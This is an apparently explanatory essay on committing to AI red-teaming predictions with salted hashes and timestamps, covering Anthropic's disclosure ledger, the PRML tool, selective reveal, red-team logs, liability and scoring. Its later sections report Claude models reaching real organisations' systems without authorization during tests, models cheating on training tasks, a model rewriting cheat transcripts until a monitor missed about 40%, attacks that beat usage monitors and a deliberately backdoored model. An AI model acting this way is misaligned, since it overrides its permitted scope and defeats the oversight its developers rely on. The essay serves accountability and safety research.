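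3. Hash the whole file, salt included, with a named function such as SHA-3-512.
4. Publish the hash and the name of the function, and have someone independent date them. She stores copies of the file in several places, because losing one character of the salt would make the commitment impossible to open.
5. Reveal the file, including the salt, once the company has fixed the fault.
6. Let readers check. Anyone can hash the revealed file and compare the result with the hash from March.

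Her entry also refers to a list of 200 requests for phishing emails, which she may never want to publish. She can hash that list separately and include the hash in the entry. When she reveals the entry, readers will know that she fixed the list in March, and the laboratory can confirm that it used the same list without making the requests public.

### Hiding and binding

A commitment is hiding if nobody can work out the text from the hash, which keeps the prediction from attackers. It is binding if the developer cannot find a second text with the same hash and reveal that one instead.

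Carlini and colleagues attribute both properties to SHA-3's pre-image resistance, which means that it is extremely hard to find a text that produces a given hash. Binding depends instead on collision resistance, the difficulty of finding any two texts with the same hash, because a dishonest author can write both texts and adjust each until their hashes match. For the 224-bit hashes in the April post, the best general method needs about 2¹¹² tries to find such a pair, compared with 2²²⁴ to find a text for a given hash. Even 2¹¹² tries, or about 5 × 10³³, is far beyond any computer, so the conclusion holds. It would not hold for an old function such as SHA-1, because in 2017 researchers published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash.

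The hiding property is easier to lose. A hash hides text only if an attacker can't guess it, and predictions tend to follow a pattern. Suppose the engineer published an unsalted hash of one line, "Phishing emails, spreadsheet, at least 50 of 200, 60%". An attacker who had seen the company's earlier predictions would know the format and could hash every plausible version of the line. With 50 kinds of harm, 100 kinds of file or disguise, 200 thresholds and 20 probabilities, there are 20 million versions. A laptop computing a million hashes a second would check them all in 20 seconds, and the matching version would reveal the attack. Her full entry is longer, but if the company reuses a template, the attacker needs to guess only the parts that change.

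The salt stops an attacker from finding the prediction by hashing guesses. A string of 64 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, can take about 10⁷⁷ values, so the attacker would have to try that many files for each possible wording of the prediction. The developer must keep the salt secret until she reveals the prediction. Websites store password salts openly beside the hashes because those salts are meant to stop an attacker from reusing work across accounts. Each prediction also needs its own salt, because revealing a shared one would let attackers start guessing the other predictions.

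Until the author publishes the text, a hash gives the public no information about what the author wrote. Carlini and colleagues warn in a footnote that the files behind their hashes "could be empty".

### Who dates the hash?

Publishing a hash proves nothing about timing unless readers can trust its date. A developer can get an independent date in several ways without showing anyone the text.

A developer can send a hash of the prediction to a timestamp authority, a service that follows the internet standard RFC 3161. The authority attaches the current time, signs the hash and time together with its private key, and returns the signed token. Anyone can check the signature with the authority's public key. Readers have to trust the authority not to backdate tokens, though the developer can reduce this risk by getting tokens from two unrelated authorities. The developer should also save the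 authority's certificates with the token so that the signature can still be checked years later, since disputes over a model's failures may reach court long after its release.

A developer can also use a transparency log, a public list to which the operator can only add entries. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how one such log, Rekor, records signatures on AI models. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, which it signs and publishes as a checkpoint. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hashes that a reader needs to recalculate the checkpoint. For example, an entry shown in the documentation of falsify is number 76,716,892 in its log, and 27 hashes are enough to check an entry in a log of that size. If the operator later altered or removed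 the entry, the log would no longer match the checkpoints that other people had saved, so the protection depends on how many people save them.

A developer can also put the hash in a transaction on a public blockchain such as Bitcoin's. Thousands of computers hold copies of the chain, and each block of transactions contains a hash of the block before it, so changing an old entry would mean redoing every later block. The time on a block can be off by an hour or two, but that is accurate enough for the engineer to show that she wrote her prediction before the tests began the next day, as long as she doesn't leave it until the last evening.

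All of these methods show only that the text existed by a certain time. After falsify checks a receipt, it prints a warning that the receipt does not show the test happened after that time. Research registries do not show this either.

A date on the developer's own website is much weaker, because readers have to take the developer's word for it.

### Anthropic's disclosure ledger

The April post had fifteen hashes, and by 2 November 2026 Anthropic's public ledger had 7,349. Each hash stands for a flaw that a Claude model found in other people's software, such as a memory error in the network analyser Wireshark. The entries are findings about that software, not predictions about Claude. The ledger is still a useful precedent because Anthropic has to keep thousands of findings secret, reveal them at different times and account for the ones it drops.

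Anthropic (2026) publishes the ledger on a dashboard with other counts. Its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by that date. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, 1,862 after a firm's review and 3,225 without one. The maintainers had fixed 629. The ledger has more than 5,087 entries because it also includes flaws Anthropic plans to report and entries it has withdrawn.

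Anthropic reveals each entry in stages:

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has not yet told the maintainer | The hash and the "date committed" |
| Anthropic has sent its report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| The disclosure window has closed | Also the flaw's identifier, the project, the type of bug and, in most cases, the complete hashed file |

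According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a reader checks an entry by downloading its file, computing the file's SHA-3-512 hash and comparing the result with the ledger. The file lists the flaw's identifier, project, title, location, description, technical details and steps for reproducing it, along with several times and severity ratings. It also contains a separate hash of the program that demonstrates the flaw, so Anthropic can commit to that program without including it in the file. Software writes these fields in a fixed order with no spaces between them, so that the same information always gives the same hash. The severity ratings that appear at the second stage can't be checked until the third, because one hash covers the whole file.

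The fields do not include a salt. This is a small risk for most entries, since an outsider would have to guess several paragraphs of technical description word for word, plus the exact time Anthropic created the record. But Anthropic leaves fields blank when it doesn't have the information, and a mostly blank record would be easier to guess. A developer whose predictions are only a few lines long should include a salt.

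Anthropic's rules for changes are better suited to copying. It never removes a hash. If it edits the details of an undisclosed flaw, it keeps the old entry, marks it as withdrawn, and adds a new entry for the new text. If a security firm later revises a severity rating, the revised value appears beside the original. A developer could treat a probability the same way, showing both the 60% the engineer gave in March and the 30% she preferred in April. Anthropic also explains why published totals fall. Three were lower on 2 November than on 2 October, mostly because many reported flaws had turned out to duplicate its other findings.

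If Anthropic withdraws a software flaw entry before revealing it, the public sees the hash and the date but never learns what the file contained. This is reasonable for software flaws, because withdrawn entries are often mistakes or duplicates. Under the same rule, a developer could hide failing predictions by withdrawing them, so it would have to reveal withdrawn predictions too.

The dates are the weakest part of the ledger as evidence. "Date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company says it can be earlier than the day on which it computed the hash or first listed the entry. An entry dated 31 October may therefore have first appeared on the page on 2 November. Anthropic publishes a single hash of the data behind each version of the dashboard, and anyone who has saved an old version can use it to detect later changes. The dashboard doesn't mention an outside timestamp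 for that hash. Getting one would cost almost nothing and would show that everything the hash covers existed by then.

Copies posted by other people can partly make up for the lack of independent dates. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) was posted to oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software, a day after Anthropic announced the dashboard. It listed the dashboard's headline figures, including the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had disclosed by then. Anthropic does not control the list's archive, so it could not quietly revise that number now. If somebody posted the hashes in the same way, every entry would have an independent date.

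### Does Anthropic reveal on time?

A commitment is of little use if its author can postpone the reveal forever, and outsiders have already checked whether Anthropic reveals flaws on time. About three weeks after the dashboard's launch, Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, reported in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten flaws had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without a reveal and another 168 would reach it within 30 days. Garrity also noticed that the ledger lacked CVE-2026-4747, the only flaw found by Mythos Preview that Anthropic had publicly identified by its catalogue number in April. The flaw was on the dashboard by November.

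Garrity had trouble working out which deadline applied. Anthropic's policy gave 90 days or until the release of a fix, whichever came first, but elsewhere it called for waiting 45 days after a fix before publishing full details. It also allowed extensions, so the ten late entries may have been within the rules. For flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the main deadline to 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the others. Maintainers can still ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic may still adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances.

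The fifteen hashes from April are harder to check in this way because their 135 days run from the date Anthropic reported each flaw, and that date can't be read from the hash. A developer that commits to a prediction should publish the hash with a calendar date for the reveal.

### Locking a threshold before the test

Anthropic built its ledger for its own needs. PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is an attempt at a format that anyone could use, with an accompanying program called falsify. It is a small project that its author has funded alone since April 2026. The author argues that a report on an AI test usually states the pass mark and the score in the same document, so readers can't tell which came first. The author thinks most testers have not cheated but lack evidence to show it.

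Before the test, a tester using PRML fills in nine fields, including the measure, the pass mark, whether the score must be above or below it, and a hash of the test data. The program puts the fields into a standard form and computes a SHA-256 hash. A public registry can then add an RFC 3161 timestamp and an entry in Rekor. After the test, the tester enters the score, and the program reports a pass, a fail, or tampering if the file no longer matches its hash. The registry normally publishes the whole file, but a sealed option publishes only the hash and its timestamps. The fields don't include a salt, but the program gives each file an identifier with dozens of random bits, which serves as a salt if the tester keeps it secret.

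The engineer could record part of her prediction this way. The measure would be the number of phishing emails from her spreadsheet test, the pass mark would be 50, and the test data would be her list of 200 requests. The required fields don't include her 60%, the name of the judge or the treatment of unclear cases. A pass mark also differs from a prediction because it is the result the tester requires for approval, and the tester may expect the model to fail.

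The author acknowledges in the documentation that a PRML receipt does not show that the score is true or that the pass mark was sensible. The author has also used PRML on the project's own claims, with mixed results that are public. The author predicted that at least three outsiders would contribute within 14 days, but none did. In October 2026 the project fixed and timestamped six pass marks for a test of SynthID-Text, a method for marking AI-written text so that software can recognise it. Eight of the twelve outcomes met the pass marks.

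To show that testers need such a tool, the author read all 29 case studies from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government programme that pairs companies with testers of AI systems. A reader could recover the rule that separated a good result from a bad one in only three, and only one of those stated a number. The omissions are notable because an overview by the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that promotes AI testing, includes "Interpretation/thresholds" among the topics of a case study. But according to the same overview, participants have to publish only limited details and not the actual test results, so the companies may well have set thresholds in advance and left them out. The count shows how little outsiders can check. The author has an interest in the answer, but has published the classification of each document so that others can dispute it.

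Hardly anybody uses PRML yet. According to its documentation, the project has produced four versions of the software in different programming languages, and no independent version exists. Several directories list PRML, including the extensions page for the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute, but a listing is not evidence of use. By late August 2026 the project had received no outside money, and nobody had paid for an independent security review. The author has promised to stop developing it unless, by 1 February 2027, an organisation requires a PRML receipt before accepting a test, a paying customer completes a project with it, or a testing platform builds it in as an option. The deadline was originally 1 December 2026. The author announced the change publicly, explaining that a project about fixing criteria in advance should not silently edit its own.

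The author considers an assurance firm's objection the strongest so far. The firm, which tests AI systems for clients, said that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing starts. If so, client and tester both have a dated copy, and a hash gives them nothing new. The objection is persuasive for private contracts but weaker for claims of foresight, because the journalists, users or opposing lawyers who doubt the developer never saw the plan and may not trust either party to it.

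### Revealing only the hits

A valid hash with an accurate timestamp can still mislead readers if the developer chooses which commitments to open. Suppose a developer commits to forty predictions about a new model, each with an independent 5% chance of coming true by luck. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, and the chance that three or more do is about one in three. If only one comes true, the developer can open that one, and its hash and date will both check out. The other thirty-nine stay closed, and readers don't know that they are predictions or that they came from the same developer.

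If a developer makes several secret predictions and opens only one that succeeded, that success is much weaker evidence of insight. In the earlier example, an outsider gave the engineer a 20% chance of having real insight, and a single successful prediction raised this to 75%. The table repeats that calculation for such a developer, again giving each prediction a 60% chance of a hit if the author is informed and 5% if not.

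| Secret predictions | Chance of at least one lucky hit | Outsider's belief after seeing one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 75% |
| 3 | 14% | 62% |
| 10 | 40% | 38% |
| 40 | 87% | 22% |

If a developer makes forty secret predictions and reveals only the one that came true, that success is almost no evidence of foresight. An outsider who doesn't know how many predictions the developer made can't tell which row applies, and a sensible one will assume the developer made many.

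Hashes make it easier than a registry does to record many predictions and reveal only the correct ones, because computing a hash takes almost no effort and the hash does not identify its author. A developer could even commit to "the new model will be easier to jailbreak than the old one" in one file and to the opposite in another, then reveal whichever turned out to be right, and so always have a correct prediction to show.

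Critics raised a similar complaint about the Mythos Preview announcement, which described spectacular successes in detail. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie called these a "highlight reel" and asked how often the model had flagged code that was fine. The April hashes don't show this, since they covered only flaws that Carlini and colleagues had decided to mention. The 94.2% on the November dashboard is a partial answer. But no outside firm had reviewed nearly 32,000 of the candidates, and Anthropic says it prioritizes the most serious ones, so the rate for the rest could be quite different.

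### Committing to the whole set

The developer can prevent selective reveal by committing to all its predictions about a model at once and promising to open every one. The engineer's company could do it like this:

1. Number the predictions from 1 to 40, and give each its own salt and hash.
2. Put the forty hashes in one list, under a sentence stating that these are all the company's predictions about the model and that no others count.
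3. Publish the list, hash it, and get an independent timestamp for that one hash.
4. Print the hash of the list, the number 40 and a date for opening everything in the model's system card.

The count lets readers see how many predictions the developer has left unopened, as it does on a registry. The hash over the list prevents the developer from dropping a prediction that failed or adding one that would have succeeded. The developer could still prepare several lists in secret and choose among them later, so the hash belongs in the system card. Journalists and rival companies download that document on the day of release, so many of them would have a copy of the hash for the one list that counts.

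The company could more simply put all forty predictions in a single file with one salt and one hash, but then it could not open one without opening the rest. A single unfixed fault would keep all forty secret, including harmless ones that readers could have checked months earlier. With separate hashes, the company can open each prediction as soon as that is safe.

The developer can also hash each of the eight fields in an entry separately, each with its own salt. The engineer could then reveal the model version, the 60%, the judge and the closing date immediately, and withhold the failure and the method. Readers could verify the revealed fields at once, which they can't do with the severity ratings in Anthropic's ledger.

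The deadline for revealing predictions needs the strictest rule. Developers often reduce jailbreaks without eliminating them, so a company that had to reveal a prediction only after fixing the fault could wait indefinitely. The company should therefore promise to reveal every prediction by a set date, perhaps a year after release, and to count any still sealed on that date as a miss. If it made 40 predictions, revealed one success and left the rest sealed, it would score one in 40. Staff who were right 60% of the time would have had about 24 successes, and people guessing would have had about two.

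Some predictions will still be dangerous to publish when the date arrives. For those, the company can give the text and the salt to the outside judge, who checks them against the hash, decides whether the prediction came true and publishes only the verdict. The public has to trust the judge on that prediction, but it does not have to trust the company about the date, the wording or the number of predictions. It can also count how many verdicts are based on unpublished predictions.

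## What should red-teaming records contain?

A hash and a timestamp show when the engineer wrote her spreadsheet prediction, but only her company's test records can show whether the company had already found the vulnerability by then.

Suppose the company's log shows that on 3 March a colleague put ten of the phishing requests into a spreadsheet and four succeeded. The engineer's prediction comes true if at least 50 of 200 requests succeed, a rate of 25%. Someone who began by thinking every failure rate equally likely, and then learned only the colleague's result, would put the chance that the true rate is above 25% at about 88%. A well-read outsider would have given the prediction a 5% chance, but given this log entry, a correct prediction would earn her no credit for insight and would show only that the company knew of the fault by 3 March.

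A log with no spreadsheet test supports the engineer's claim if staff log everything they try. A critic may doubt that they do, since people also test informally. The company can respond by searching its stored conversations with the model. Anthropic did a similar search in 2026 to find out whether its models had reached the internet during tests. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. An auditor could search the conversations stored by the engineer's company for phishing requests in spreadsheets in the same way.

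### Eight entries for every test

The table shows how the colleague's test of 3 March could appear in the log.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis, written before the test | "Requests in a spreadsheet will succeed more often than typed ones." Saved at 09:10. |
| Model snapshot | 1 March |
| Safeguards | System prompt 14 on, filter version 6 on. Checked by sending a request that the filter should block. |
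| Tester, access and hours | One employee, ordinary account, two hours |
| Attempts, including failures | Ten requests, one attempt each. Four succeeded. |
| Judgement | Judged by the tester under the written rule. All ten replies saved. |
| Decision | Sent to the safety team, which ordered a larger test |
| Later edits | 5 March: successes corrected from five to four. The old figure stays visible. |

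A hypothesis written before a test helps distinguish a hunch that worked from a lucky find that the tester later remembers as a hunch. Over time, written hypotheses also show how often the team's hunches are right, which is useful evidence when the team makes a formal prediction.

The entry for safeguards has to state what somebody checked, because people often assume that a filter is running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that filters it had assumed were running had been off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the lapse lasted eleven months, until April 2026. The entry also helps readers interpret failures, because a model that fails with its filters off may still be safe in the version customers use, which has them on.

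Red-teaming records should include failed attempts, so that readers can tell how much effort a success took. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on whether Claude Mythos Preview might act harmfully of its own accord, describes a test in which Anthropic's staff asked the model to rewrite transcripts of a model cheating on its training tasks so that a monitoring program would be less likely to notice. With one rewrite each, every cheat still scored high enough for the monitor to treat it as a severe issue. With up to 50 rewrites each, and the monitor's reasoning visible between rounds, about 40% of the cheats fell below that level. Both results are correct, but the monitor would look robust to a reader who saw only the first.

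The log should record how the tester judged success, which matters as much here as in a prediction, and it should keep the raw replies because judgements change. In July 2026 Anthropic attributed a set of incidents mainly to faulty test equipment. In September, after studying the same transcripts more closely, it concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims earlier about what the models believed. Readers can follow the change because both accounts are public and dated.

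### Writing down the assumptions

A test result also depends on assumptions that testers rarely write down. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers list and justify them. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They start from the usual reasoning in safety testing, which runs from "our testers could not make the model do this" to "the model is safe to release". For an existing model, that step needs three assumptions:

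1. The testers thought of every important way in which the model could cause harm.
2. The test tasks stand in well for the dangerous ones, so that a model that fails the test could not do the real thing.
3. The testers got the model to perform as well as it can.

Predictions about future models depend on seven assumptions, including that testers can foresee new kinds of harm and forecast accurately. Barnett and Thiergart say that forecasters might earn some confidence through a good track record, but that no such records existed at the time of writing. They also doubt there will be time to build such a record, since there may be few generations of models before a dangerous one.

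Under their proposal, outside experts would review each justification, and development of a high-risk system would stop if any assumption lacked one. They also think many of the assumptions cannot be well justified today, so the rule would stop a lot of work, and a developer who disagrees about the danger will reject it. But a red-team log only needs to state the assumptions, not justify them. The engineer can write "we assume that the filter works the same way on uploaded files as on typed text," and a reader can later see which assumption failed.

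Red-teaming records should include how each assumption about the test setup was confirmed. During cybersecurity exercises in 2026, Anthropic's staff told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the exercises had left the internet open, and that neither company knew. A log copied from the instructions would have recorded "no internet access", but in a log with a field for how this was confirmed, that field would have been blank. Barnett and Thiergart don't include isolation from the internet in their list of assumptions, which they present as incomplete.

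### What Anthropic published about Mythos Preview

Developers' published reports usually summarize such records without reproducing them. The update on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published on 7 April 2026 alongside the model's system card, is unusually detailed and can be checked against the eight entries.

In one test, a staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks trying to get harmful behaviour past the programs that monitor how staff use Claude inside Anthropic. Anthropic reports that an early monitor withstood five of ten moderately clever strategies and a later one withstood 7.5. The best strategy beat both almost every time. The tester developed the attacks mostly against the early monitor, so the later one faced an easier test. The exercise found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them and considers none as severe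 as those it already knew about.

That account covers the tester, the hours, the version, the failures and part of the decision. It includes no forecast made before the exercise, so readers can't tell whether the result of 5 out of 10 surprised anyone. They also can't check the comparison with weaknesses Anthropic already knew about, because Anthropic withheld the details to keep them out of future models' training data. That is a sensible reason, and publishing a hash of the full version would still have let Anthropic prove later what it knew in April.

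Anthropic also reported deliberately training a model to start putting bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The standard pre-release audit of the model's behaviour missed this, but a separate monitoring system detected it.

Anthropic quotes an admission in the system card that the company was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed" when it first let staff use Mythos Preview. Monitoring during training had shown loosely similar cheating, which raised some concern, but it was unclear how this would carry over to real work. This is much better than writing "we knew there were risks", because it separates what staff had seen from what they failed to infer.

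On 10 April, within three days of publishing the update, Anthropic revised it and added a changelog. One change narrowed the discussion of future risks, which could have been read as covering all risks of this type, to failures like those already found in Mythos Preview. Another clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of the training monitor. The changelog describes these changes but doesn't print the old wording, so readers need a saved copy of the first version to compare the two.

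Few published records are this detailed, and OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o was much less so. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades the safety practices of AI companies. Its summer 2026 index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) a D-. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, explain that a C+ means the tests vary in quality and outsiders have little input.

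### Which April statements could the July incidents test?

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organisations during the misconfigured exercises. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither Anthropic nor the organisations noticed at the time. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

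None of the models involved in the incidents was Mythos Preview, so the incidents cannot directly confirm or refute the April update's claims about that model's character. They are better evidence about Anthropic's procedures.

| Statement in April | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitoring does not cover most evaluations | The incidents happened in evaluations and went unnoticed for months | Confirmed |
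| Staff log most evaluation runs and can investigate them afterwards | A review of 141,006 runs found three incidents by its second day, but missed the fourth | Mostly confirmed |
| Mythos Preview occasionally ignores instructions and norms to get round obstacles, even at the risk of damage | Other Claude models did something similar, with worse results | Fits the family of models, untested for this one |
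| The errors found in Anthropic's own processes are no significant risk at this level of capability, but would be too serious for better models | A different error let an older, weaker model reach real systems | First half looks too confident |
| Mythos Preview probably has no hidden goals of its own | Anthropic found no such goals in the other models | Untested |
| The overall risk of significantly harmful outcomes is very low | No outcome on that scale | Untested |

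The first two statements held up best, but they are findings rather than predictions, since Anthropic was describing its own equipment. The first shows that Anthropic knew in April that its monitors did not cover most evaluations, but it began its review only on 23 July, two days after a disclosure by OpenAI that its models had broken out of a test. Anthropic could have investigated months earlier using the logs, but nobody was reading them.

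The fourth statement covers only errors that Anthropic had found by April, and the open internet connection was not among them. Anthropic also reserves "significant" for very large harms. Even so, in the January incident, a predecessor that Anthropic describes as far less capable than Mythos Preview did real damage through a careless setup.

That incident also weakens one of the arguments in the update. Anthropic reasoned that if earlier models, including Opus 4.6, had been pursuing dangerous goals, warning signs would have appeared after their release. By then its logs already contained the incident, but nobody had noticed it. The argument isn't refuted, because the incident happened in testing and Anthropic found no sign of a hidden goal in it, but how reassuring a lack of warnings is depends on how thoroughly people have searched for them.

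Anthropic also made a statement in April that resembles a forecast, writing that it would probably rate the risk higher if a much more capable model showed similar tendencies. In August it raised its risk rating for misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", The Next Web reports. Because Anthropic chooses the rating itself, the forecast tested its consistency more than its foresight.

In its September assessment, Anthropic claimed partial foresight of the incidents. It said that they were not a new kind of failure and that it had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier system cards. It also said that its testing before release "did not anticipate them", because it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and had no solution within the permitted scope. Both statements are plausible. The dated, public system cards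 support the claim that Anthropic knew the class of failure, but they contain nothing that would have led a reader to expect this failure in this setting.

### Reports from outsiders

A developer controls its own log, so it helps to also have dates recorded by people it does not employ. If a researcher reported the spreadsheet attack to the engineer's company on 5 March, the attack had already been found when the engineer predicted it on 9 March, even if the company's log omits the report. If the first report arrived in May, it is independent evidence that she was right. Britain's AI Security Institute created such a record on 4 August 2026 by reporting an incident from its own testing of Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently.

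For ordinary software, researchers already create such a record through private reports with a disclosure deadline, like those Anthropic sends to maintainers. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains why this system fits AI models badly. Users expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one miss is less useful than a report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter. Users also can't usually see which version of a commercial model they are using. Once the company has changed the model, nobody can reproduce the problem, and a researcher who did not record the date and exact wording may have no evidence of it.

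Cattell and colleagues propose that developers publish each model's intended purpose and limits in detail, so that outsiders can check its behaviour against them. An independent panel would settle disputes, and software would check whether a reported fault can be reproduced. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intended purpose and scope. Read literally, "unexpected" would exclude a fault the developer had predicted, so a company could reject reports of faults listed in its own register of predictions. A panel should judge reports against the published purpose alone.

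For jailbreaks, even the first step often fails. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete routes for reporting them, according to Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety research organisation MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. For chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, a researcher has to be accepted into a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's express consent. The company then grades the report under criteria that the researcher can't see, and it has an interest in a low grade.

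At some companies, a jailbreak report may leave almost no record. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security faults. Google relies instead on feedback buttons in its products and argues that jailbreaks need long-term work by several disciplines, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute. A thumbs-down gives the user no receipt and no space to describe the method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests. He says he got only an automated reply, but even that would establish the date of his report.

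The people making these complaints report jailbreaks themselves and would benefit from better terms, but they quote the companies' own programme rules. They also point to a better arrangement, a channel Anthropic opened for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 after the US government cut off access to that model over an alleged jailbreak. Anyone can use the channel without a confidentiality agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing, and tell other affected companies.

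For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by one standard, alert all affected companies at once and publish figures on how long fixes take. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988, and FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends it reports about AI. The clearinghouse's date stamp would be its most useful feature for checking claims of foresight, because neither the developer nor the researcher could alter it.

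### Why a developer may prefer to write nothing down

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies ignore reports because they fear lawsuits. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". The same fear applies to recording a company's own predictions.

In American law, someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused their injury. What is reasonable depends partly on which risks the defendant knew about or should have known about. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant is careless if

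B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. A written prediction can give the plaintiff a figure for P. Suppose a company's staff put a 10% chance on a fraud that would cost users $20 million, and a fix would have cost $500,000. The expected loss is $2 million, four times the price of the fix. Without the document, the two sides' experts would argue about the 10%. Juries seldom do this sum, but they easily understand a memo that predicts the harm. The engineer's own 60% would help a plaintiff less, because it is the chance of a test result and not of anyone losing money.

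Product liability raises the same problem. Under the American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of the law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks. A log entry that names both a fault and a possible fix is strong evidence of such a defect. Lawyers still dispute whether a chatbot counts as a product. A jury may also award punitive damages if it decides that a company knew of a danger and consciously disregarded it.

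A company's candid written account can also be used against it outside court. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, cited the company's own account to point out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's answer suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

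Companies often put lawyers in charge of the testing so that attorney–client privilege covers the records. But in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege covers what employees tell the company's lawyers, not the underlying facts, so a plaintiff can still ask the tester under oath whether an attack worked. Privilege also defeats the purpose of a register, because courts generally do not let a company rely on privileged material to help its case while withholding the rest. A developer that wants credit for its foresight has to disclose the whole record, including the unfavorable parts.

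Federal Rule of Evidence 407 gives companies some protection when they log repairs, because a plaintiff may not use a fix made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. The rule does not cover what the company predicted or decided before the injury.

Legislators could go further and create a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. One bill, SB 3444, would have limited developers' liability for mass harm from the most advanced AI. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI testified for it in April 2026 but retreated after a public backlash, while Anthropic lobbied against it. A general limit on liability gives developers no reason to write anything down. A narrower rule could bar plaintiffs from using a prediction as proof that the developer knew of a fault, if the developer registered the prediction before release and acted on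 it. Plaintiffs would have to remain free to use all other evidence, or companies would register known faults to keep them out of court.

Keeping no records is also risky. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, including what proper testing would have revealed. By that standard, a developer that avoided a test every competent red team would run could still lose, and it would have no record to show that it took care. Once it expects a lawsuit, it must also preserve the records it has. If it deletes electronic records to keep them from the plaintiff, a judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable. Staff messages and outsiders' reports will exist in any case, and the plaintiff will use the most damaging ones as evidence.

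Whether the engineer's entry helps or hurts her company in court therefore depends heavily on the decision logged beside it. If no decision is logged, the plaintiff has a dated warning that nobody answered. If the log reads "filter extended to uploaded files on 12 April, retest found 3 successes in 200", the company can show that it looked for the fault, found it and fixed it.

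## How should a set of predictions be scored?

The engineer's spreadsheet entry is one of forty predictions that her company lodged for its new chatbot, and an outsider has to score all forty. The company will want to talk about the entry if it comes true, and critics will if it fails, but neither outcome is strong evidence. Someone who gives honest 60% forecasts should be wrong four times in ten, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns that scores on individual questions are not very informative.

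### Coverage and precision

Suppose two developers each register predictions about a chatbot that a competitor is about to release. Over the next year, people find 15 vulnerabilities in it. An outsider can compare each list with the 15 in two ways:

coverage = vulnerabilities found that the developer had predicted / all vulnerabilities found

precision = predictions that came true / all predictions made

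| | Predictions | Matched | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 200 | 14 | 14/15 = 93% | 14/200 = 7% |
| Developer B | 12 | 6 | 6/15 = 40% | 6/12 = 50% |

Developer A can claim that it foresaw nearly every failure, and Developer B can claim that half of its predictions came true. Both could have achieved these results without any insight. If about 215 kinds of failure are plausible and A picked 200 of them at random, it would match 14 of the 15 that occurred, on average. B could have filled half its list with near-certainties, such as "someone will publish a jailbreak".

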